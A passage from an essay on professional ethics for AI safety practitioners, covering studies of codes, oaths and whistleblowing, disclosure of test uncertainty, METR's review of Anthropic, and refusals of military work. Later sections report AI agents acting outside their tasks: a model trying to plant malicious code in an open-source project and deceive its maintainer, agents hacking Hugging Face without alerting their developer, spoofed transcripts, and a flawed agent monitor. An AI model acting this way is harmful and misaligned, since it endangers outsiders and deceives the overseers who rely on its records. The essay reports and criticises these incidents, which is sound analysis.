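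This limits the most effective choice in the earlier calculation, which was for many engineers to refuse together. Anyone may still refuse alone. NSPE's notice lists the right of individual engineers and firms not to bid among the things the 1978 decision left untouched. Employees who act through a union are also in a better position than competing firms, because Congress exempted ordinary union activity from the antitrust laws. A professional society could much more safely require testers to give every buyer the eleven-in-twelve figure, because buyers would still be free to purchase the product and would be better able to judge it.

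## What experiments and surveys show about conduct

A code or an oath helps the marchers only if it changes what engineers do. Davis's argument also depends on engineers generally putting safety first. Researchers have tested whether codes and oaths change behavior, and have asked people what they did when they saw something wrong. The participants were mostly students, online workers, civil servants and ordinary programmers. None of the researchers set out to recruit AI safety practitioners.

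### Reading a code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most came from questions programmers had posted on an online forum, on topics such as collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and reporting a problem.

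The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds, because with about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect an effect only if the code changed the answers of at least roughly a quarter of the people who saw it. On the dilemma about reporting, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 59% of those who hadn't. That gap would matter a good deal if it were real, but chance could easily produce it in groups this small. The control group had also just read about ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. McNamara and colleagues cite eight earlier studies of simulated decisions in other fields. Six found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two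 found no effect.

One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official inspections and cut emissions only while they lasted. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write such software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics. Only 12 of the 63 students said they would. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen story when asked about recent news, and none of them said they would write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that knowing how such a project ended may influence decisions more than reading a code of ethics. But the study did not randomly assign students to know the story, and those who follow the news may be more careful anyway or may have guessed the question's purpose.

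These answers also bear on the replaceability argument. If 40% of professionals would write the software and each decides independently, an employer who asks five of them has a 92% chance of finding at least one who agrees, close to the 0.9 in the earlier calculation. At the students' rate of 19%, the chance falls to 65%, well below the level at which refusing alone began to beat staying. So a professional norm wouldn't have to persuade everyone before refusal became worthwhile. However, asking ten people at that lower rate would raise the employer's chance to 88%, and a large company can ask many more.

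Of 105 professional programmers asked, only 39 knew that ACM had a code of ethics, although 100 thought ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

### Taking an oath

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested honesty oaths on a much larger scale, with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. The team asked 44 researchers to suggest oaths, chose 20 of the suggestions, and added a plain oath and a group that swore nothing. In an online game, players sorted numbers into odd and even, earned a penny for every second left on the clock, and reported their own earnings. The experimenters gave 35% of the reported earnings to the Red Cross, so players who under-reported kept more money, and they faced no penalty for it.

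| What players promised or affirmed | Players who under-reported | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| To provide honest information in this study | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| The same, to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| The same, upon their honour | 28.1% | 18.5% |
| The same, because they are honest people | 27.8% | 17.9% |
| The same, understanding that misreporting is forbidden | 21.5% | 12.0% |
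| To be honest when reporting their income from the sorting task | 18.5% | 11.6% |

Ten of the 21 oaths reduced cheating by more than chance would easily explain. The most effective one simply named the exact act that players might lie about, and it nearly halved the lost tax. Appeals to honour, character and trust did little. The evidence for particular wordings is weaker than the table suggests, because no oath did significantly better than the plain one after Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. It still gives reason to doubt the loftier oaths proposed for AI engineers. Both the Oxford Oath and the Hinton Oath are closer in style to the third and fourth rows than to the last. An oath more like the most effective one would require testers to sign the sentence "I have listed every condition I did not test" at the foot of each report.

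Players who took the oath just before reporting their income declared slightly more of it on average (87.4%) than those who took it a few minutes earlier, before the sorting task (85.0%). If an oath's effect can shrink at all in a few minutes, an oath that an engineer takes at graduation may have little effect ten years later. The stakes were also tiny, since the average player earned 49p and would have saved about 17p by declaring nothing.

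People who draft oaths may also be bad at judging which ones will work. Before seeing the results, 34 of the project's own researchers forecast how well each oath would work, and their forecasts had almost no correlation (0.07) with the oaths' actual ranking. Members of the public predicted the ranking no worse than the researchers did.

In other experiments, oaths usually reduced dishonesty a little. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% among future managers who had the chance to sign an oath, although the statistical evidence for that fall is borderline. The oath more than halved the lies that benefited the sender at the receiver's expense. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small overall reduction across a series of experiments, but in one of them the people who took the oath lied more.

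All these experiments measure people telling outright lies for their own benefit. The engineer in the camera case is tempted instead to leave out a caveat for the company's benefit while reporting only true numbers. An oath might help with that too, but these results don't show that it would.

### Predictions and behaviour

McNamara's professionals reported what they thought they would do, and people can be badly wrong about that. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) cites an experiment at the VU University in Amsterdam that measured the difference between what people predict they will do and what they do. A stern, formally dressed experimenter told 149 students, one at a time, about a sensory deprivation study in which six people in Rome had spent time in complete isolation. He said that all six had panicked, some had hallucinated,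 and the researchers had carried on when two asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked each participant to write a message persuading fellow students to volunteer. The message had to use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and it could not mention the harmful effects.

He then left the participant alone in a room with a computer, a mailbox and some forms from a university ethics committee. Anyone who thought the study was unethical could report it anonymously by putting a form in the mailbox. The study did not actually exist. A separate group of 138 students read a description of the situation and predicted what they and the average student would do.

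| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

The task resembles writing the camera company's brochure, because the writer knows what is wrong with the product and has to leave it out. More than three-quarters of the students wrote the message, although they had very little to lose by refusing. They were there for €7 or course credit and could leave at any time without a penalty, and the people at risk were students they had named themselves.

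Of the 14 who reported the study, nine had also written the message, so an employer or regulator can't assume that the people who did a piece of work were happy with it. Personality tests did not distinguish those who reported from those who obeyed or refused, but 14 people are too few to show much.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much people overrate themselves. Students who read the description saw the whole situation on paper, including the forms, while those in the laboratory had a few minutes to notice the forms and think of using them. Some in the laboratory may also have assumed that the committee would stop the study without their help, since the experimenter had mentioned that the committee was already reviewing it. But people at work are often in that position too. An engineer may not think of reporting a problem, or may assume that someone senior already knows.

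Obedience also varies a lot with the setting. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, all 53 military officer cadets refused at least one order to give another person a shock. Roughly two-thirds refused at least a tenth of the time, and six refused more than nine times out of ten. Civilians in an earlier experiment refused more often than the cadets. Military training may make people more obedient, or more obedient people may become officers. Unlike the students in Amsterdam, who had one chance to refuse, the cadets had dozens.

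### Loyalty to colleagues

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked online workers to imagine witnessing seven offences, from the theft of a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the culprit if it were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a family member. Among the first 83 participants, those who valued fairness over loyalty were moderately more willing to report.

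That correlation doesn't show causation, so the team ran an experiment. Before rating the same offences, 142 people wrote short essays, half on why being just matters more than being loyal and half on the reverse. Those who argued for fairness averaged 4.98, and those who argued for loyalty averaged 4.47. The essays made almost no difference when the culprit was a stranger (5.48 against 5.37), but a large one when it was a relative (4.44 against 3.56). A second experiment with 151 people, who thought the essays belonged to a separate study, gave a similar but smaller result. Every group wrote an essay, so we can't tell whether thinking about fairness made people more willing to report or thinking about loyalty made them less willing. In a further experiment, Waytz and colleagues found that encouraging fairness over loyalty also increased real reports in an online marketplace.

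Stabbings and stolen tips differ greatly from an undisclosed test condition, but the finding that loyalty matters most when the person at fault is close probably still applies. An AI safety practitioner who reports a misleading evaluation is usually reporting colleagues she knows well, on behalf of strangers. In a small team that has worked together for years, loyalty could discourage reporting more than the confidentiality clause does.

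Loyalty can also encourage people to report wrongdoing. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that would-be whistleblowers also weigh one loyalty against another, and that reminding employees of the larger groups they belong to may make reporting easier. A profession in Davis's sense would be one of those groups. An engineer who identifies with her profession could tell the police about the daylight recordings out of loyalty to other engineers, even while feeling disloyal to her team.

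### People who had seen wrongdoing

Dungan and colleagues also studied people who had faced the decision at work, using a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Of these, 3,770 had personally seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. In that group, 1,764 had reported it to someone who could act on it, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or a journalist, and 1,312 had not reported it at all. Most of the rest had told only friends, family or co-workers, and the researchers left them out.

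On these figures, 57% reported the problem, about six times the rate in Amsterdam. Part of the reason must be that telling one's boss counted as reporting. Of the 1,764 people who reported, 1,677 did so inside their agency, and 272 of those also went outside it, for example to Congress, the police or a union. If AI companies are similar, nearly every warning will reach a manager, and whether it does any good will depend mainly on what the manager does with it.

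Of the 14 factors the researchers tested, concern for people outside one's own group was the strongest predictor of reporting. Each step up on a five-point scale raised the odds of reporting by 32%. Worry about harming the organisation or one's relationships with colleagues lowered the odds by about 12% per step, although this effect became statistically marginal once the researchers accounted for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. People who understood which agencies handle reports were also more likely to report wrongdoing.

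Fear of reprisal predicted how willing people were to report an imagined case, but not whether they had reported the real one. Perhaps people who imagine blowing the whistle think mainly about what would happen to them, while people who see actual fraud think more about the fraud. But the survey came after the event, which could hide an effect that fear had at the time. Some people who reported may have become less afraid because nothing happened to them, and others more afraid because something did. Concern for others has the same problem, since reporting a wrong may well lead people to see themselves as someone who stands up for others.

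Waste, which AI testers seldom deal with, made up 60% of the wrongdoing, and dangers to public health or safety made up only 4%. Federal employees also tend to have more job security than people at a technology company, and they own no shares in their agency.

Outsiders seem to misjudge why people report wrongdoing. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a second study, in which 150 people from many professions greatly overestimated the importance of organisational factors and underestimated that of loyalty and concern for others. A company that makes the same mistake might put all its effort into a reporting form. The form could still affect whether people report inside or outside the organisation, since organisational factors were the only ones that predicted that choice in the federal survey. But it may have less influence on whether they report at all.

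### What AI developers say about their work

An interviewer spoke with 40 AI developers from around the world between February and October 2022, promising them anonymity and agreeing not to discuss particular companies or projects. Of the 37 who answered a question about ethical uncertainty, 27 said they had been unsure at some point in the previous five years of the ethical thing to do with a model or dataset.

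When asked where they had gone or would go for help, 15 developers mentioned trusted colleagues and 11 mentioned managers. Nine thought there was nowhere to go, and four had access to experts. Only one would have asked the people the system affected, and none would have looked at a code of ethics. This fits with how few of McNamara's professionals knew that ACM had one. A better-written clause 1.3 therefore wouldn't have reached these developers, but their colleagues would have. The opinion of the engineer's teammates on the eleven-in-twelve figure may matter more than AAAI's.

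Four developers had known what was right but been unable to do it. Three left their team or company, and said they had nobody to turn to and that whistleblowing was not a realistic option. The fourth stayed, having worked through other problems well with the same team, but believed that developers who break ranks get blacklisted even when the public admires them. So at least some people refuse by resigning quietly, and the public record of named resignations will miss them.

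Developers also described what kept them from thinking about ethics. Some mentioned the rush to release products. Others said that getting a system to work takes nearly all of their attention, and one described spending six hours trying to get a software package to run. The most common obstacle was incentives. Several felt that all that counted was profit or whether a decision would look bad in the press, and one complained that protecting a company's reputation could mean overstating what its AI can do. This is the opposite of disclosing limitations, and the developer seems to have thought it was fairly normal.

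The 40 people who agreed to a 45-minute conversation about ethics were presumably interested in the subject, so developers at large are probably less aware of these problems than they were. The interviews also predate ChatGPT and the enormous growth of AI companies that followed, and incentives to release products quickly have weakened little, if at all, since then.

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied developers who build software on models other people trained. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed another 86, and compared their concerns with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. Developers were generally well aware of dangers such as leaked data, biased output and deliberate misuse. But they often did too little about them, especially at the start of a project and when choosing a model.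 Some developers were much more thorough than others.

Gao and colleagues report that developers struggled mainly because they lacked concrete guidance at every stage of the work. Poor documentation of the models and gaps in their own knowledge made the problem worse. The Amsterdam students, by contrast, knew what was wrong and did as they were told. If Gao and colleagues are right, many failures to protect outsiders come from people who would be willing to act but don't know what to check.

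Downstream developers also rely on what testers disclose. The finding about documentation suggests that testers and model companies tell them too little. The finding about model selection suggests that disclosure alone isn't enough, since a developer who hardly checks a model before adopting it won't read far into its documentation either. A practitioner who wants developers to notice a limitation may have to put it where they can't avoid it, such as in the error message.

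The sample probably makes developers look better than they are. Gao's team wrote to 667 people through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 13 gave an interview. The other five interviewees came from the team's own contacts. People who ignored the invitation may well care less about safety than those who accepted.

### Salary, shares and the limits of a vignette

People responding to a vignette know they face an ethical question and can see the possible answers. At work, nobody points these out, so someone who would give the right answer on a questionnaire can fail because the question never comes up. Developers in the 2022 interviews often saw their choices as purely technical, and the engineer who tests the cameras in daylight may simply be using the recordings the company supplied.

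The other big difference is the amount of money at stake. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017, *Motivating Whistleblowers*) found that financial rewards significantly increased the chance that people would report lawbreaking. The prospect of losing money should therefore make people less likely to speak up, and the sums at an AI company can be very large. Suppose an engineer will receive shares worth $400,000 if she stays until next spring. Objecting to the brochure could put the shares at risk, along with her salary and perhaps her right to stay in the country. Experimenters can't impose a loss like that on volunteers, and the honesty game, where a lie was worth 17p, is a poor guide to how she will behave.

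Real jobs also offer options that vignettes leave out. An engineer can ask a colleague, collect more evidence, do half of the task, or raise the matter again in a month. The federal employees had options like these, and more than half reported what they saw, while the students in Amsterdam had a few minutes alone with a computer. So answers to vignettes probably overstate how many people would refuse when doing so would seriously harm them, but may understate how many would find a safer way to raise a concern internally.

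AI safety practitioners could be more or less likely to speak up than people in any of these groups. They chose a job looking for harm, so they may score high on concern for others, the best predictor of reporting among the federal employees. They are also harder to replace than most programmers, which should make objecting safer. But many joined their company because they believe in its mission, so loyalty to the company can feel like concern for the public, and a report that damages the company can feel like a betrayal of both.

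## Cases of disclosure, and of tests that reached outsiders

An engineer who decides to speak up about a test still has to work out what to write, and the disclosure clauses in the professional codes give little detail. At a minimum, her readers need to know what she tested, what she didn't test, how uncertain the result is, who paid for the work and what she is withholding.

Reviewers can usually disclose the limits of their work, and the developer's control over it, in a few sentences. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) do so before presenting any findings in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the independent evaluator METR, so readers can quickly judge roughly how far to trust the review. They say that it is "relatively lightweight" and that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They also disclose that Anthropic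 could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but redacted nothing. METR made some minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, none of which altered a conclusion.

Readers need to know who paid for a test because a tester who hopes for more work from a client has a reason to be lenient. They also need to know when evidence is missing, or they will assume that the published evidence is complete. Uncertainty is the hardest part to explain, especially when a test found nothing wrong.

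### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Its testers ask 300 questions and get no dangerous answers. "No failures in 300 trials" is true, but many readers will take it to mean that the chatbot doesn't fail.

If the chatbot fails on any given question with probability p, the chance of 300 good answers in a row is (1 − p)^300. The testers can look for the value of p at which they would get such a clean result only 5% of the time:

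(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

At 95% confidence, the test rules out only failure rates above about 1%. (This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.) If people ask the chatbot a million such questions a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 dangerous answers. The real number might be 9,000, 50 or zero, since all of these fit the result. To lower the limit to one dangerous answer a day, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

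The testers have a technical responsibility to run the 300 trials properly and a professional duty to tell people that, given the result, there could still be up to 10,000 failures a day.

Even the 1% figure holds only if the 300 questions are like a random sample of what people will ask. Suppose 2% of real questions are about doses for infants, and the testers didn't think to include any. If the chatbot gets half of those wrong, it will give 10,000 dangerous answers a day on infant doses alone. Asking another 3,000 questions like the first 300 would lower the calculated limit to 0.1% without revealing any of these errors.

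The questions also have to be independent. If the testers wrote ten questions and reworded each one 30 times, they may have closer to ten trials than 300, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%. Even with 300 independent questions, the limit doubles to about 2% if the scorer misses half of the dangerous answers.

The calculation fails when people misuse the model deliberately. Someone who wants a dangerous answer will keep trying until a prompt works and may then post it online, so the failure rate will depend on how many people copy it. A similar problem arises if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave differently afterwards. The testers should therefore publish the 1% with an account of how they chose the questions and which kinds of use they left out.

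### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about Anthropic that show how much an outside evaluator can do and where the client can stop it. The longer one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This matters outside Anthropic because, if models help to build their successors, regulators and others may have less and less time to react to each new model.

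Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR disclosed a great deal about the way it did the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

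METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate is based partly on a composite of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

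Like the 1% in the chatbot example, that interval covers only one source of error. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR published that wider range too, but a reader who saw only "1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8" would have been much too confident.

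METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and called that guess substantially uncertain. It disclosed that the team was not unanimous on the main estimate.

The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns a report Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less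 than two".

The gap of 0.03 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a factor of two. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its review, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's review was more cautious. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra also notes that Anthropic said in a securities filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

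As far as anyone can tell, "not yet by a factor of 2" was Anthropic's honest best guess, and "1% error" was the camera company's. In both cases the writer picked a true statement that would worry the reader less than the full evidence would. Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR the private version, since nobody outside could otherwise have made the comparison.

Anthropic's record on disclosure is mixed in other ways too. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded survey of staff. But the August report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts, disclosed an embarrassing gap in one of Anthropic's safeguards that the company hadn't noticed for eleven months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at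 first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he now calls them "very cool" because the company revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose, though this assumes that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst.

### Secrecy for safety

Readers can't check METR's longer document, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might well have read it differently.

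Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says more generally that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of what it knows would help malicious people or competitors. The company therefore shows that material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

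This is a serious argument. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up too much, publishing a guide to speeding it up could increase that danger. A company that expected everything to be published might also refuse to admit outside reviewers, and then outsiders wouldn't even have METR's conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic probably redacted more this time partly because METR had seen far more sensitive material.

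But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. The reason for keeping the anthrax recipe secret is obvious, and the testers gain nothing from doing so. Anthropic, by contrast, both benefited from the redactions and decided how far they went. METR could object, but it has to stay on reasonable terms with AI companies to do its work, and it openly acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. So METR still depended on Anthropic in a way, even though it took no fee.

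The case for secrecy is strong for technical details that a competitor could copy. It is weaker for a forecast of how fast the company expects to move, because a competitor might find the forecast useful but a legislature would find it very useful. Secrecy does not justify the wording "not yet by a factor of 2", because Anthropic could have written "roughly two" without revealing any secret.

The company could also show the evidence to people who don't build AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment, but wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. A congressional committee, which doesn't need Anthropic's goodwill, could read it in private, and a second group of evaluators could check whether METR interpreted the evidence sensibly. In either case the public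 would still have to take somebody's word, but not just one organisation's.

METR secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. An evaluator should probably refuse any contract without that right, because a report with undisclosed redactions looks complete when it isn't.

### The AI Security Institute's test in July

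METR's work at Anthropic mostly involved documents and interviews. Other tests let a model act, and in the summer of 2026 two of those tests reached people who had nothing to do with them.

*Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs measuring how well seven models could solve a security challenge on a simulated network. To find out the most a model could do, the testers left the models connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, both of which were common practice. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, models acted outside the task against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving the change.

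The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided only because people were vigilant. Some of these people were members of the public, who were in effect doing unpaid safety work for a government test they didn't know about.

Those exposed included the maintainer, others the model tried to contact directly, and GitHub, which hosts the project. None of them had agreed to take part. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and within about an hour staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. AISI told GitHub before it told the public, worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had dealt with, and contacted other affected parties. The public learned of the incident within nine days of its discovery, as *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber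 testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported it on 6 August.

That is fairly quick, and AISI was frank about its own mistakes. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment soon enough as models became more capable. Nobody had built live monitoring for this kind of test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, but the model also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were fine.

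AISI also warned that it couldn't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with recorded incidents, which is 21% of its 43 runs. That figure isn't a reliable estimate of the model's underlying rate, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent. Five other models had no recorded incidents, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. By the earlier formula, nine clean runs rule out only rates above about 28%, so this test doesn't show that those five models are safe.

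AISI has since changed how it runs these tests. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and AISI is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also adding checks that a task can be solved by the intended route, searching past tests for similar behaviour, and planning an outside review with METR. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why the model behaved as it did.

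### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI was larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the period from 26 June to 13 July, during which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were in contact, and about 700 took part in the hack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company never intended to release. Hugging Face stores the work of many developers, and neither they nor Hugging Face had volunteered to take part in an OpenAI evaluation.

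Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, but only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. Protecting outsiders therefore depended entirely on the humans and their monitoring.

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spend six days on its premises. Wijk and colleagues published their account on 26 August, about six weeks after the last day it covers. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, and the investigators stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They were studying how the agents behaved and reasoned, so their account is better evidence about the models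 than about how OpenAI treated Hugging Face. About 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so testers can't simply trust an agent's own record of what it did.

All of this was voluntary. The investigators needed OpenAI's permission to come in and worked under terms that let the company redact, whereas an American air-crash investigator can inspect the wreckage and publish the findings without the airline's permission.

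At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI had used until 21 July to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified the fixes.

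### The rules for research on people

Scientists who experiment on people must follow much stricter rules. The main US rules, known as the Common Rule, build on the Belmont Report and apply to federally funded research. An ethics board reviews a study before it starts. Researchers tell volunteers about its purpose and risks, and volunteers can leave at any time. A board can waive consent only if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable otherwise. Researchers must then explain the study to participants afterwards, where appropriate.

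The rules also require researchers to promptly report any unanticipated problem that involves risks to "subjects or others". Federal guidance suggests telling the ethics board within a week if the problem has seriously harmed someone, and within two weeks otherwise.

The Common Rule wouldn't bind a British government body or a company that pays for its own research. Even if it did, the maintainer probably wouldn't count as a human subject, because AISI was collecting information about models and never planned to study the maintainer. Yet the maintainer seems to have a stronger claim to protection than a volunteer in a psychology experiment, who has at least agreed to take part. The maintainer bore some of the risk of the research without knowing that it existed.

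Researchers at the University of Minnesota did something similar earlier, without AI. They sent deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of Linux, the widely used operating system, to see whether they would notice. The university's ethics board had decided that this wasn't research on human subjects. When the maintainers found out in 2021, they were furious about being experimented on and banned contributions from the whole university. The researchers withdrew their paper. They had deceived people on purpose, which is worse than failing to foresee that a model would. But AISI and OpenAI can't say again that they didn't foresee it, because people in the field now know that it can happen.

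Testers can't ask for consent from everyone a model might reach on the internet, but they can have someone outside the team review any test in which a model could reach outsiders, as an ethics board would. Most tests don't need the open internet. Some practitioners will object, with some justification, that a closed network can't show what a real attacker could do, but that is a reason to run a few open tests under very good controls. Some will also object that review would slow down urgent work, but reviewing those few tests need not take long.

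Telling people afterwards is easier still, and the case for it is stronger. The therapists' duty in Tarasoff depended on an identifiable victim, and after an incident like AISI's the testers often know exactly who was affected. Only the testers know that the strange messages came from an AI model in a test. A maintainer who has just rejected a suspicious change from a stranger may spend weeks searching the project for more like it, and an email from the testers explaining what the model did, and where, could save most of that time.

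## Cases of refusal over military and surveillance work

The makers of military and surveillance systems build them for use on people who haven't consented, whereas AISI and OpenAI never intended their tests to affect outsiders. Many AI practitioners accept military and surveillance work when the purpose is legitimate. Others have declined it, petitioned against it or resigned over it.

### Project Maven and Google's pledge

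In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. In spring 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". The number of signatures later passed 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out some applications, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms.

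The employees got much of what they wanted from Google, but other contractors, including Palantir, carried on with Maven. The pledge lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025, Google removed both prohibitions in a post that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, helped to write. Hassabis later told an interviewer that the principles hadn't changed, because Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its harms. Alex Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay from July 2026, objects that this isn't a principle at all, because a company that promises only to judge each case as it comes can never be caught breaking its promise.

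### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail the best-known refusal, which came from a company rather than an employee. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

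Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that based on its training and testing, the company had no confidence that Claude could handle either use safely. Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

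In the argument about weapons, the refusal follows from a disclosed limitation, so the argument would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough. The argument about the law would still apply, because a model that profiled people without mistakes would be more worrying, like the perfect camera system with a bad police list.

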